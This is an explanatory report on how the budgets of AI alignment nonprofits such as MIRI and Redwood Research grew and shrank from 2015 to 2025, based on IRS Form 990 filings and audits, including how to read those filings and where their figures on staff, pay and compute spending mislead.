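# Budget growth of AI alignment nonprofits in public filings, 2015 to 2025

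## What public filings show about a nonprofit's budget

AI alignment research studies how to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend, and how to tell when a system does not. Theoretical alignment research uses mathematics and conceptual argument, and its costs are mostly salaries. Empirical alignment research consists of experiments on AI models, so it also requires engineers and computing power, or compute. A group can buy compute as hardware, rent it as cloud time, or get it by paying for access to a company's model.

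METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to autonomous AI research. FAR.AI, another nonprofit, describes its research agendas as "too resource-intensive for academia" in *FAR AI, Inc*, its profile on the charity-rating site Charity Navigator.

AI alignment nonprofits spend far more than they did a decade ago. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, spent $1.7 million in 2015, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page of tax filings republished by the US newsroom ProPublica. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. A common explanation for such growth is that the work became experimental and needed more staff and compute. For US nonprofits, anyone can check much of this explanation against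 public records.

The main record is Form 990, the yearly return that most tax-exempt organisations file with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) require the full form from a charity with gross receipts of at least $200,000 or assets of at least $500,000. Each organisation with its own tax number normally files separately, and an officer signs the return under penalty of perjury.

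### The parts of the form

Part I is a one-page summary that lists the year's figures beside the previous year's. In MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2024), revenue was $1,534,913 and expenses were $6,508,701. MIRI covered the gap of almost $5 million from its reserves and still had net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) of $15.2 million at the end of the year. The expenses were $4,895,175 for pay and benefits, $280,536 for grants to others and $1,332,990 for everything else.

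The same page shows 28 employees. That number comes from the wage forms for the calendar year, so it includes everyone who was on the payroll at any point in the year. It is usually higher than the number employed on any given day.

Part VII lists the pay of all officers, directors and trustees, whatever they earn. It also lists key employees, meaning staff with influence over the whole organisation or control of at least a tenth of its activities or budget, if they earn more than $150,000. The five best-paid other employees are listed if they earn more than $100,000. Pay from related organisations is in a separate column. METR's return for 2024 shows that Elizabeth Barnes, who led the organisation, received $172,737 from METR and $75,637 from a related organisation, so only the first amount was a cost to METR.

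Part IX, the statement of functional expenses, matters most for a study of budgets. Its rows divide spending by type, and its columns divide it by purpose into programme, management and fundraising. Line 5 covers pay for officers and key employees, and line 7 covers other salaries and wages. Together they make up the wage bill. Lines 8 to 10 cover pensions, benefits and payroll taxes, line 11 covers fees to outside contractors, line 14 covers information technology, and line 22 covers depreciation.

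Lines 5 and 7 can mislead unless they are added together. From 2023 to 2024, MIRI's line 5, for officers and key employees, rose from $1.3 million to $3.1 million, while its line 7, for other wages, fell from $2.8 million to $1.2 million. The total rose only from $4.1 million to $4.3 million, which suggests that most of the change came from reclassifying similar staff. The total is slightly inconsistent because the IRS tells filers to include officers' benefits in line 5 but report other employees' benefits on separate lines.

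The balance sheet, in Part X, separates net assets that donors have restricted to a purpose or a later period from those the organisation can spend freely. It also has a line for grants promised but not yet paid.

An organisation reports the money it gives away on Schedule I for recipients in the United States and on Schedule F for recipients abroad, both with a threshold of $5,000. Readers can find pass-through grants, which one nonprofit receives and hands on to another, in these schedules. The first organisation reports such a grant as an expense, and the second reports expenses when it spends the money, so adding the two totals counts the same dollars twice.

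Organisations with audited accounts also reconcile them with the return in Parts XI and XII of Schedule D. The totals can differ even when both are correct. For example, audited accounts can include the value of donated services and office space, which the IRS excludes from revenue and expenses on the form.

### Why expenses are the better measure

Revenue is a poor measure of a nonprofit's size when the organisation depends on a few large grants, because of when those grants are recorded. Under the US accounting standard for nonprofits, an organisation records the full present value of a multi-year grant as revenue in the year of the award.

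Suppose that a nonprofit spends $3 million a year and has no other income. At the start of the first year a foundation awards it $9 million, payable in three equal yearly instalments. Leaving discounting aside, its figures would be these:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash received | $3m | $3m | $3m |
| Revenue on Form 990 | $9m | $0 | $0 |
| Expenses | $3m | $3m | $3m |
| Revenue less expenses | +$6m | −$3m | −$3m |
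| Net assets at year end | $6m | $3m | $0 |

Reported revenue is three times the organisation's real size in the first year and then falls to zero, although the staff do the same work throughout and the foundation pays on schedule. The deficits in years 2 and 3 reflect planned spending of the grant, not financial distress. Discounting changes little. At 5 per cent, with each instalment paid at the start of its year, the award is worth about $8.6 million on the day the foundation makes it, and the other $0.4 million is recorded as revenue later. The IRS accepts this treatment but does not require it, so two nonprofits with identical grants could report different revenue.

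Revenue in actual filings swings just as much. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risk of AI systems acting against human interests, had revenue of $13.9 million and expenses of $2.3 million in 2021, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. In 2024 its expenses were $2.9 million, about a quarter higher than in 2021, even though its revenue had fallen to $22,060. MIRI's revenue more than tripled in 2021, to $25.6 million, while its spending fell by 12 per cent.

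Expenses can also be misleading for organisations that make grants. The accounting rule for multi-year grants applies to the giver as well as the recipient, so a nonprofit that promises such a grant can record its full present value as an expense at once. If an organisation gives away large sums, its spending excluding grants is a better guide to the size of its own operation. Hardware purchases distort expenses less. An organisation that treats its servers as an asset spreads their cost over several years as depreciation, so the expense appears later than the purchase.

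To compare growth over periods of different length, the usual measure is the compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly rate that would carry spending from its first value to its last:

g = (E_last / E_first)^(1/n) − 1

Here E_first and E_last are expenses in the first and last year, and n is the number of years between them. MIRI's expenses rose from $1,652,563 in 2015 to $6,508,701 in 2024, a factor of 3.94 over nine years. The ninth root of 3.94 is about 1.165, so spending grew by about 16.5 per cent a year. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, which accounts for some of the growth.

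The formula uses only the first and last years, so it can be badly misleading when spending rises and falls in between. For Redwood, it gives growth of only 7.7 per cent a year from 2021 to 2024, yet Redwood spent more than $12 million in both 2022 and 2023. A short first year also distorts the result. An organisation that opens in October reports only three months of spending for that year, so growth measured from that base will look very high.

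### Limits of the filings

The expense table has no separate line for compute, which is the most serious gap for anyone who wants to know whether experiments drove the growth. Cloud bills usually go on line 14, information technology, which the IRS defines to include hardware, software, technical support, website design, security and fees to technology contractors. A figure of $1 million on that line might be nearly all compute or mostly laptops and subscriptions. Some compute may also be reported elsewhere, since equipment rental belongs under office expenses on line 13, with postage and telephones, and depreciation of an organisation's own servers belongs on line 22. Line 14 is therefore a rough indicator of compute spending, and the true amount could be higher or lower. Compute that a company provides free does not appear in the expense table at all.

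Staff numbers are also incomplete, because independent contractors appear in neither the wage bill nor the employee count, even when they work on the same projects as employees. Their fees go on line 11, and Part VII lists only the five best-paid, and only if they received more than $100,000. If the residual category on line 11, "other fees for services", exceeds a tenth of total expenses, the filer has to itemise it on a separate schedule, which sometimes helps. FAR.AI says on its financial disclosures page, *We are committed to transparency*, that it works with contractors as well as employees. Dividing expenses by the employee count would make such an organisation look more expensive per head than one that hires everybody.

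Public filings mostly don't show who a nonprofit's donors are. Charities of this type must give the IRS the names of their larger contributors, according to the IRS's *Forms, Schedules, and Instructions for U.S. Tax-Exempt Returns*, but the public version of the return omits them. It shows how much money came in, and readers have to look for the source in funders' own grant records. The source is harder to find when the gift came through a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants.

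A project can also operate for years without a return under its own name. Under fiscal sponsorship, a registered charity receives and spends money for a project that has no tax-exempt status of its own, and combines the project's costs with its own in its return. FAR.AI was a sponsored project of the Players Philanthropy Fund for most of 2022 and became a separate organisation that October, so its first return omits most of its 2022 spending. The same can be true of any young group, and the year a group first appears in the filings may be the year it left a sponsor rather than the year it was founded.

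Much alignment research cannot be identified in Form 990 filings. State universities whose income is exempt by law do not file the form. A private university files one return for the whole institution, which does not show the budget of an individual laboratory. Companies, including the large AI developers that have alignment teams, file nothing comparable. Foreign organisations need not file if they normally receive no more than $50,000 a year from US sources and have no significant activity in the United States other than investing. For a London organisation such as Apollo Research, British company records are the nearest substitute.

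Adding up the available returns therefore does not give the field's budget. The returns are much better for tracking how one organisation changed from year to year, provided that it kept the same legal form and sorted its costs the same way.

### When the returns become public

A return is due on the fifteenth day of the fifth month after the financial year ends. MIRI, Redwood, METR, FAR.AI and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) all use the calendar year, so their deadline is 15 May. According to the IRS, an automatic extension moves it to 15 November, or to the next business day if that falls on a weekend. For 2025 returns, the extended deadline was Monday, 16 November 2026. The penalty for missing it is mild. An organisation with gross receipts above about $1.3 million can owe $130 a day, up to $65,000.

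Early filers' returns for 2025 have been public for months. ProPublica's page *Farm Arts Collective Inc*, for example, had a small arts charity's 2025 return by July 2026. The alignment nonprofits' returns have taken longer to appear. In late August 2026, the latest return on FAR.AI's own list was for 2024, and ProPublica had METR's return only for 2024. As of June 2026, *Alignment Research Center*, a profile on the filing-data site Grantable, had ARC's figures for 2021 to 2024.

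In January 2026, the newest returns on ProPublica for MIRI and Redwood were also those for 2024. Returns for calendar year 2025 were not yet due then, and both organisations may have filed them since. The last year with a public return from all five organisations is 2024.

MIRI's chief financial officer signed its 2024 return on 7 November 2025, ten days before that year's extended deadline, and ProPublica had the figures by January 2026. At that pace, 2025 returns filed just before the 16 November 2026 deadline would reach the public databases around the turn of the year. Anyone who wants a return sooner can ask the organisation, which must by law provide a copy on request unless it has already put the return online.

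## Machine Intelligence Research Institute: growth without large compute bills

MIRI is the only one of the five US organisations whose returns cover the whole decade, and for most of it MIRI did theoretical work. According to MIRI (2025), it focused mainly on technical research into how to build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe from 2000 to about 2022. Since then it has mostly tried to persuade the public and governments that nobody should build such AI yet. Its spending almost quadrupled between 2015 and 2024, so MIRI is a good test of whether an alignment budget can grow without experiments on large AI models.

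The figures up to 2024 in the table below are from MIRI's tax returns on ProPublica. The 2025 figures are from its *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025*, dated 15 July 2026, and follow slightly different accounting rules.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Wage bill | Wage bill as share of expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1,659,357 | $1,652,563 | $628,510 | 38% | $2,256,838 |
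| 2016 | $2,358,852 | $1,764,736 | $945,315 | 54% | $3,103,359 |
| 2017 | $5,937,897 | $2,123,167 | $1,165,585 | 55% | $7,646,931 |
| 2018 | $5,708,399 | $3,660,550 | $1,942,497 | 53% | $8,905,891 |
| 2019 | $4,756,765 | $6,050,067 | $3,213,484 | 53% | $8,620,818 |
| 2020 | $7,839,756 | $7,715,556 | $4,114,200 | 53% | $9,558,726 |
| 2021 | $25,558,423 | $6,805,494 | $3,976,960 | 58% | $29,612,703 |
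| 2022 | $1,906,891 | $5,329,275 | $3,540,146 | 66% | $23,759,962 |
| 2023 | $1,863,044 | $6,882,810 | $4,122,654 | 60% | $19,657,902 |
| 2024 | $1,534,913 | $6,508,701 | $4,306,304 | 66% | $15,242,215 |
| 2025 (audit) | $4,582,028 | $7,655,642 | $3,864,457 | 50% | $12,369,862 |

MIRI's spending grew at an average rate of about 16.5 per cent a year from 2015 to 2024, or 16.6 per cent if 2025 is included. It rose by 36 per cent a year to its highest level to date in 2020, fell by 31 per cent over the next two years and then partly recovered.

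### Growth to the 2020 peak

MIRI's revenue rose before its spending did, going from $2.4 million in 2016 to $5.9 million in 2017 while expenses rose by only about $360,000. Part of the new money came from people who had made fortunes in cryptocurrency. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) mentions a 2017 gift of $1.01 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, from an anonymous investor. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, also gave what MIRI called major support to that year's fundraiser. The date of the anonymous gift is not quite certain, because the donor list in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* puts that investor's first large gift in 2018 and credits a different Ethereum investor with one in 2017.

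MIRI used the money to hire. From 2018 it recruited software engineers as well as researchers for new lines of work, and its wage bill rose from $1.2 million in 2017 to $4.1 million in 2020. Besides officers and directors, the returns list up to five employees who earned more than $100,000. MIRI listed none in 2017, two in 2018 and five in 2019. The best paid was Edward Kmett, a programmer known for his work on the language Haskell, who received $221,795 in 2018 and $599,902 in 2021. The 2021 figure was more than MIRI's three paid officers received combined.

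Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, awarded MIRI its largest grant of this period, about $7.7 million, in 2020. That is slightly more than the $7.6 million in contributions MIRI recorded from all donors that year, so MIRI probably recorded part of the grant in another year. The EA Forum wiki page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* puts Open Philanthropy's total support at over $14.7 million by July 2022, about half of it from this grant.

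Wages account for 53 per cent of the increase in spending between 2017 and 2020. ProPublica's summary data do not break down the other $2.6 million, which would include benefits, payroll taxes, contractors and rent, and could include some rented computing. At the end of 2022, all the equipment and other fixed assets on MIRI's books had cost about $253,000, according to the balance sheet and notes in its *Independent Auditor's Report* for 2023. Unless MIRI had already sold or scrapped much equipment, it never owned a large computing cluster.

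### The 2021 gifts and the years of spending from reserves

Two cryptocurrency gifts made up 78 per cent of the $25.6 million that MIRI recorded as revenue in 2021. The anonymous investor gave 3,001 MKR tokens, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. In May, Buterin gave ether worth $4,378,159.

MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of the larger gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025. The audits show the restricted balance falling on schedule, from $11,085,297 at the end of 2022 to $8,585,297 a year later and $6,085,297 at the end of 2024. The 2024 balance is $492,468 higher than the remainder in MIRI's announcement. MIRI's 2021 return shows a loss of $495,133 on sales of assets, so the difference probably arose because MIRI recorded the tokens at their value on the day they arrived and sold them for a little less.

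Spending fell while this money was coming in. In its end-of-2024 update, MIRI said it had scaled back its alignment research in 2021 and 2022 while it reconsidered its strategy. Most of the cut was in costs other than wages. Between 2020 and 2022, wages fell by 14 per cent, from $4.1 million to $3.5 million, while all other expenses halved, from $3.6 million to $1.8 million.

From 2022 to 2024 MIRI spent $18.7 million and took in $5.3 million, covering the difference from its reserves. It held no fundraiser between 2019 and late 2025. Net assets fell by $14.4 million, about $1 million more than the combined deficits, because its shares lost $2.4 million in value in 2022 and regained only $1.5 million over the next two years. By 2024 donations were no longer MIRI's main source of income. Its tax return for that year lists $595,907 in contributions and $894,015 from interest, dividends and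 sales of investments.

During these years of low revenue, MIRI spent the larger gift at roughly the pace the donor had set, and its expenses rose 22 per cent from 2022 to 2024.

### From research to communications and policy

What MIRI spent the money on changed more than the total did. Its audits divide expenses by purpose, in millions of dollars:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
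| Research | 3.58 | 5.10 | 3.25 | 1.76 |
| Outreach | 0.19 | 0.95 | 1.76 | 3.80 |
| Management and general | 1.45 | 0.89 | 1.45 | 2.01 |
| Fundraising | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Total | 5.36 | 7.10 | 6.48 | 7.66 |

Outreach spending grew almost twentyfold in three years and made up half of all spending in 2025, while research spending fell by nearly two thirds from its 2023 level. The research figures overstate how much alignment research MIRI did, because it counts most of its policy work as research. In its IRS return for 2024, MIRI described the research programme as technical work in support of AI governance and listed papers on the limits of AI evaluations and on verifying international agreements. In December 2025, MIRI said it still supported a small amount of in-house alignment research. Very little of the policy work legally counted as lobbying. MIRI reported spending $56,933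 on lobbying in 2024, less than 1 per cent of its expenses.

The research figure for 2023 also includes another group's work. MIRI held donations for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI and surveys researchers about it. MIRI began the year with $489,315 set aside for AI Impacts, received $921,000 in new restricted grants and ended with $416,870. If all the new grants were for AI Impacts, MIRI released $993,445 for the project's costs that year, equal to 14 per cent of MIRI's total expenses. So a good part of the rebound after 2022 may not have been MIRI's own growth. The same calculation for 2024, using MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2024* (2025), gives about $560,000.

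*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* dominated MIRI's budget in 2025. The book, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, and Nate Soares, its president, argues that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. Spending on contract services doubled to $1.5 million, two thirds of it for outreach. Advertising rose from $250 in 2024 to $350,309, and spending on conferences and travel almost quadrupled, to $279,213. MIRI received $377,593 from book sales and royalties, but says that producing and promoting the book cost far more than that. The 2025 budget was MIRI's second highest ever, although salaries fell by 10 per cent and it had no experimental programme.

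MIRI spent more than it forecast in both 2024 and 2025. In late 2024 it projected spending of $5.6 million for the year, but its return shows 16 per cent more. In December 2025 it expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, and the audited total was 8 per cent higher. Forecasts in fundraising posts are therefore a weak substitute for a filing, even late in the year.

MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser, its first in six years, had a target of $6 million. It raised $3.4 million, including a $1.6 million matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). In early 2026, MIRI also received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor.

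Contributions and grants in the 2025 audit total $2.3 million from all sources, so at least $1.1 million of the $3.4 million fundraiser counts as revenue for a later year. With the two new gifts, MIRI's 2026 revenue should be about $14 million or more, compared with a median budget of $8 million for that year.

### The wage bill and the jump in executive pay

Wages went from 38 per cent of MIRI's expenses in 2015 to 66 per cent in 2024, but the share did not rise steadily. It jumped to 54 per cent in 2016 and stayed within two points of that until 2020, so wages and other costs rose at about the same pace during the years of fast growth. The share rose again after 2020, mainly because MIRI cut its other costs, then fell to 50 per cent in 2025.

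MIRI's wage bill rose after 2022 even though its reported staff fell from 32 employees in 2022 to 28 in 2024. On these rough counts, the wage bill per person rose from about $111,000 to $154,000. More than half of the increase in the wage bill went to Yudkowsky, whose pay rose from $188,233 in 2022 to $573,477 in 2023 and $599,970 in 2024. MIRI gives no reason for the raise in its 2024 return, but it does state that the board compares officers' pay with salaries elsewhere and that members with a conflict of interest do not vote on it.

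Line 5 of MIRI's expense table, which ProPublica labels "executive compensation", rose from $1,312,328 in 2023 to $3,132,826 in 2024. Other salaries fell by a matching amount, so the increase does not appear to be a large raise for MIRI's leaders.

The 2023 amount equals, to within a dollar, the combined pay of five people on that year's pay list: Yudkowsky, Soares, the chief executive Malo Bourgon, his deputy Alexander Vermeer, and Benya Fallenstein, a research fellow. In 2024 the same five received $1,513,779, or 15 per cent more, but the amount on line 5 was over twice that. It was $405,000 more than the reportable pay of all eleven employees on the 2024 list, which totalled $2,727,472 and included researchers and communications staff whose salaries MIRI had previously put on line 7. The $405,000 is probably part of the deferred pay and benefits in the list's next column, where two researchers,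 Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, have $354,945 between them.

The group of people counted on line 5 had already changed once. From 2016 to 2022 the line held the pay and benefits of three officers, so its rise from $536,744 to $1.3 million in 2023 also came partly from a change in who was counted. The sum of the two lines is much more reliable. In 2023 and 2024 it matches the salaries in the audits to within a dollar, and in 2022 it is about 1 per cent too high because it includes the three officers' benefits. But it leaves out the chief financial officer, Jimmy Rintjema, whom MIRI paid $117,221 in 2024 as a contractor based outside the United States.

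### What a theory group buys

The audit for 2023 has the fullest picture of what MIRI paid for in a year when research was still its main expense. MIRI's spending by type was as follows:

| Type of expense | 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employee salaries | $4,122,654 | 58.1% |
| Contract services | $1,424,141 | 20.1% |
| Rent and occupancy | $383,110 | 5.4% |
| Employee benefits | $360,562 | 5.1% |
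| Grants to others | $318,000 | 4.5% |
| Payroll taxes | $277,500 | 3.9% |
| Office expenses | $86,686 | 1.2% |
| Conferences | $54,545 | 0.8% |
| Travel | $25,533 | 0.4% |
| Depreciation | $24,056 | 0.3% |
| Insurance | $19,930 | 0.3% |
| Meals and other expenses | $3,545 | less than 0.1% |
| Total | $7,100,262 | 100% |

Salaries, benefits and payroll taxes make up 67 per cent of the total, and contractors bring the share to 87 per cent. Most of the rest is rent and grants. There is no line for compute, or even for information technology.

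MIRI could still have bought some compute under other headings, but office expenses and depreciation together come to only 1.6 per cent of spending. Contract services are harder to rule out, because MIRI assigned $932,271 of them to research and the audit does not name the contractors or describe their work.

Two later documents make a large hidden compute bill unlikely. The information technology line in MIRI's IRS return for 2024 was no more than $106,808, or 1.6 per cent of expenses. The 2026 budget in MIRI's fundraising post allows $2.3 million for research, with $2.1 million for people and $0.2 million for everything else. By then MIRI was doing mostly policy work, so the budget is weaker evidence about its earlier research. Even so, nothing in the accounts from 2022 onwards looks like the cost of training or running large models.

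MIRI bought $340,156 of fixed assets in 2024, mostly to fit out an office, and its depreciation began to rise that year. The notes to its 2025 audit list leasehold improvements at $281,572, furniture and equipment at $330,483 and software at $8,170, all at original cost.

### Reconciling the 2023 audit with the tax return

MIRI's audit for 2023 shows revenue of $2,998,202, and its tax return for the same year shows $1,863,044. Both are correct. The difference of $1,135,158 comes from two items that accounting standards include and the IRS leaves out:

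| 2023 | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts | $2,998,202 | $7,100,262 |
| Unrealised gains on investments | −$910,574 | none |
| Donated office space | −$224,584 | −$224,584 |
| Other differences | none | +$7,132 |
| Tax return | $1,863,044 | $6,882,810 |

Unrealised gains are increases in the value of shares that MIRI still held at the end of the year. The auditors count them as income, while Form 990 leaves them out of revenue and adds them to net assets separately. The donated office space was in Berkeley, and MIRI valued its free use at local market rents, recording that value as both a donation and a rent expense. The two entries cancel out, so the donated space makes MIRI look larger without changing its surplus or deficit. Because of the donated space, more than half of the $383,110 for rent in the audit was not a cash cost.

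The two adjustments exactly account for the revenue gap. A difference of $7,132 remains in expenses, about 0.1 per cent of the total.

The gap in revenue was even larger in 2022, when the audited figure was minus $490,936 and the tax return showed $1,906,891. The audited figure was negative because the shares MIRI held lost more value than it received from donors. Expenses on the two documents differed by only $32,530, the value of that year's donated office space.

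MIRI's next audit revised its 2023 revenue and expenses down by $23,556 each, apparently because the auditors now subtracted investment fees from investment income instead of counting them as an expense. MIRI's tax return for 2024 still counts such fees as an expense, which is why its total is $27,581 higher than the audited one.

The 2025 audit reports no donated office space, so the only adjustment to expenses may be that year's $25,168 in investment fees. If so, MIRI's 2025 return will show spending of about $7.68 million, roughly $35,000 below the 2020 peak.

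## Redwood Research: from $2 million to $13 million and back to $3 million

Redwood Research ran experiments on AI models from its first year, so its accounts are a better guide than MIRI's to what empirical alignment research costs. Its early projects were on interpretability, the study of how a model produces its outputs, and on adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to make it fail.

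Redwood's spending rose more than fivefold from 2021 to 2022, barely changed in 2023 and then fell by 77 per cent. Part of the rise and much of the fall came from Constellation, a shared workspace in Berkeley that Redwood ran until 2023. The figures in this table are from Redwood's tax returns on ProPublica:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Wage bill | Wage bill as share of expenses | Net assets at year end |
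|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13,904,248 | $2,341,569 | $672,650 | 29% | $11,562,679 |
| 2022 | $12,049,894 | $12,759,191 | $5,060,767 | 40% | $10,853,382 |
| 2023 | $10,036,347 | $12,590,834 | $3,320,863 | 26% | $8,298,895 |
| 2024 | $22,060 | $2,922,498 | $742,219 | 25% | $6,497,522 |

The 2021 figure is probably a low base. Redwood's three paid officers each received $56,250 that year, which is three months' pay at $225,000 a year, so they may have been on the payroll only from October.

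### Why revenue of $22,060 was not a collapse

Redwood took in $36.0 million in its first three years and spent $27.7 million, so it began 2024 with $8.3 million in net assets and could go a year without a new grant. Multi-year grants can count as revenue all at once, so a year with almost no revenue after three years of high revenue does not show that funders had left.

Most of the 2023 income came from a few awards. Open Philanthropy lists $5.3 million in general support for Redwood that year and $3 million for Constellation. The Future of Life Institute, which also funds AI safety work, reported a $500,000 grant to Redwood in July. If Redwood recorded all three awards in 2023, they made up $8.8 million of its $9.4 million in contributions.

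Redwood's cash and savings rose from $5.6 million to $6.1 million in 2024, according to its full return on Siviq, which republishes tax filings. The extra cash seems to have come from settling older balances, since "other assets" fell by $5.5 million and "other liabilities" by $3.7 million. The $426,334 left in other assets was a balance with Constellation.

The fall in expenses is much better evidence that Redwood shrank.

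### What Redwood bought

Expense breakdowns for 2022, the peak year, and 2024 show what changed. The 2022 figures below are from Intellispect, another site that republishes filings, and the 2024 figures are from Siviq.

| Type of expense | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Wage bill | $5,060,767 | $742,219 |
| Benefits and payroll taxes | $437,629 | $99,955 |
| Rent and occupancy | $2,069,711 | $7,932 |
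| Information technology | $1,385,692 | $269,966 |
| Contractors, except legal and accounting | $1,260,055 | $337,323 |
| Office expenses | $1,189,449 | $569,932 |
| Travel | $601,682 | $6,456 |
| Legal and accounting | $212,813 | $39,046 |
| Grants to others | $0 | $679,955 |
| Everything else | $541,393 | $169,714 |
| Total | $12,759,191 | $2,922,498 |

Redwood had 38 employees in 2022 and 6 in 2024. In 2022 its four paid officers and five best-paid technical staff together earned $2.5 million, half of the wage bill. Daniel Ziegler, a member of the technical staff, was the highest paid, at $384,872.

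Redwood reported three programmes in 2022: AI research, Constellation, and a one-month training course called MLAB (Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp). Constellation probably accounted for much of the $2.1 million in rent, and some of the travel spending may have been for trainees and visitors.

Wages account for 42 per cent of the $10.4 million increase in spending from 2021 to 2022. Information technology accounts for at most 13 per cent, a figure that assumes Redwood spent nothing on it in 2021. Redwood may have put some of its compute under office expenses, as it appears to have done in 2024, but the two categories together account for at most a quarter of the increase. So Redwood's fastest growth came more from people and premises than from compute, although all its research was experimental or close to it.

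### How Constellation became a separate organisation

Redwood opened the Constellation office for its own staff and a few other groups. By the time Open Philanthropy gave $3 million towards it, people from about 20 organisations used the office, including some Open Philanthropy staff. Open Philanthropy still described Constellation then as a project of Redwood. *Constellation general support*, Open Philanthropy's record of a later $3.2 million grant, dates the $3 million award to June 2023 and calls Constellation an independent research center.

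The payroll narrows down the date of the split. James Bregan, whom Redwood's 2022 return lists as head of Constellation operations, received $145,833 from Redwood in 2023, equal to seven months' pay at $250,000 a year, and $103,953 from a related organisation. Nathaniel Thomas, who had been Redwood's president, received $183,333 from Redwood, equal to eight months' pay at $275,000 a year, and $91,091 from the related organisation.

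That organisation was Constellation. The 2023 pay it reported for the two men, listed in Lucido Data's *Constellation Research Center Inc*, exactly matches the amounts in Redwood's return. Bregan therefore probably changed employers at the start of August, and Thomas a month later.

The IRS recognised Constellation as tax-exempt in January 2024, according to Holdings' *Constellation Institute Inc*, a profile under the organisation's later name. Redwood reported no related organisations in its 2024 return, although Bregan was still its unpaid secretary and treasurer.

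As part of the separation, Redwood transferred $4,341,360 from a grant restricted to Constellation, along with other assets, in 2023, according to the *Constellation Research Center* page on Cause IQ, a nonprofit database. Constellation received $4,895,655 in contributions that year. GrantExec, a grants database, lists two grants from Redwood in 2023 totalling $5,095,655, the smaller about $200,000. If the smaller grant was exactly $200,000, the larger was $4,895,655, the same as Constellation's total contributions. In that case, Redwood was Constellation's only donor in 2023, and the other assets were worth about $554,000.

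Redwood's 2023 expenses include this transfer, which makes its spending look much closer to the 2022 level than it was. Excluding the transfer, Redwood spent $7.7 million and Constellation $2.8 million. The combined $10.5 million was 18 per cent less than Redwood alone had spent in 2022. The fall may have been larger, because the combined figure counts some money twice if Redwood paid Constellation for desks late in the year.

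The workspace's cost in a normal year is harder to estimate. Thomas, writing in 2023 as Redwood's chief executive, put it at about a third of the $20 million commonly cited as Redwood's funding. The same share of Redwood's 2022 spending would be $4.3 million. Constellation's first return suggests a higher figure. If Constellation spent most of its $2.8 million between August and December, its annual rate was nearly $7 million, though some of that could have been setup costs. It had 13 employees and earned $1.1 million in service fees.

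Constellation has since become much larger than Redwood. Its 2024 revenue was $12.6 million, according to Lucido Data, and Open Philanthropy lists two further grants to it totalling $16.75 million.

### How much of the fall was research

Redwood's expenses fell by $9.67 million from 2023 to 2024. Grants to others account for $4.42 million of this, pay and benefits for $2.87 million, and all other costs for $2.38 million. Almost all of the fall in grants comes from the transfer to Constellation, which fell from $4.9 million to $680,000.

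Redwood's wage bill fell because some staff left and others moved to Constellation's payroll, but the returns only partly show how much each contributed. Four technical staff whom Redwood lists as leaving during 2023 had received $720,519 from it that year, and three managers who moved to Constellation had received $407,304. The remaining $1.45 million of the fall relates to people Redwood did not have to name, who could have been researchers, trainers or workspace staff.

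The table below gives a rough split of Redwood's whole budget, in millions of dollars, based on Thomas's estimate. It assumes that Constellation accounted for a third of Redwood's spending in 2022 and cost the same per month until the end of July 2023.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training | 8.5 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Constellation, run by Redwood | 4.3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Transfers to Constellation | 0 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
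| Other grants | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | 12.8 | 12.6 | 2.9 |

On these assumptions, Constellation accounts for about 70 per cent of the fall from 2023 to 2024, and lower spending on research and training accounts for most of the rest. Redwood had already cut back during 2023, so research and training account for about 64 per cent of the fall from 2022 to 2024. If Constellation cost less than a third of the budget, the cut to research was even larger.

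Most of the fall had other causes, though the separation made it look sudden. Redwood's research spending probably dropped by about three quarters in two years. Excluding grants, Redwood spent slightly less in 2024 than in 2021.

### Compute, contractors and the small wage bill of 2024

Wages were 25 per cent of Redwood's expenses in 2024, a surprisingly low share for a research group, partly because the expenses included its last transfer to Constellation. The transfer consisted of a $250,000 grant and $429,955 of office improvements, and the improvements required no cash from Redwood that year. Excluding the transfer, wages were 33 per cent of expenses.

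Compute was the other large cost. Redwood's list of contractors who received more than $100,000 in 2024, as Siviq reproduces it, includes three suppliers of computing power or model access:

| Supplier | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| DigitalOcean | Compute for research experiments | $297,902 |
| Lambda Cloud | Compute for research experiments | $175,201 |
| OpenAI | Access to models for experiments | $150,018 |
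| Total | | $623,121 |

That is 28 per cent of expenses excluding grants, and 84 cents for every dollar of wages. The true figure could be higher, because the list leaves out smaller suppliers.

The total is also more than twice the $269,966 on Redwood's information technology line for 2024. At least $353,000 of compute must therefore have been reported on other lines, most likely under office expenses, which were $569,932 for a group with six employees. More than half of Redwood's compute may also have been left off the technology line in 2022, when office expenses were $1.2 million, although a busy shared workspace would have needed a lot of food and supplies too.

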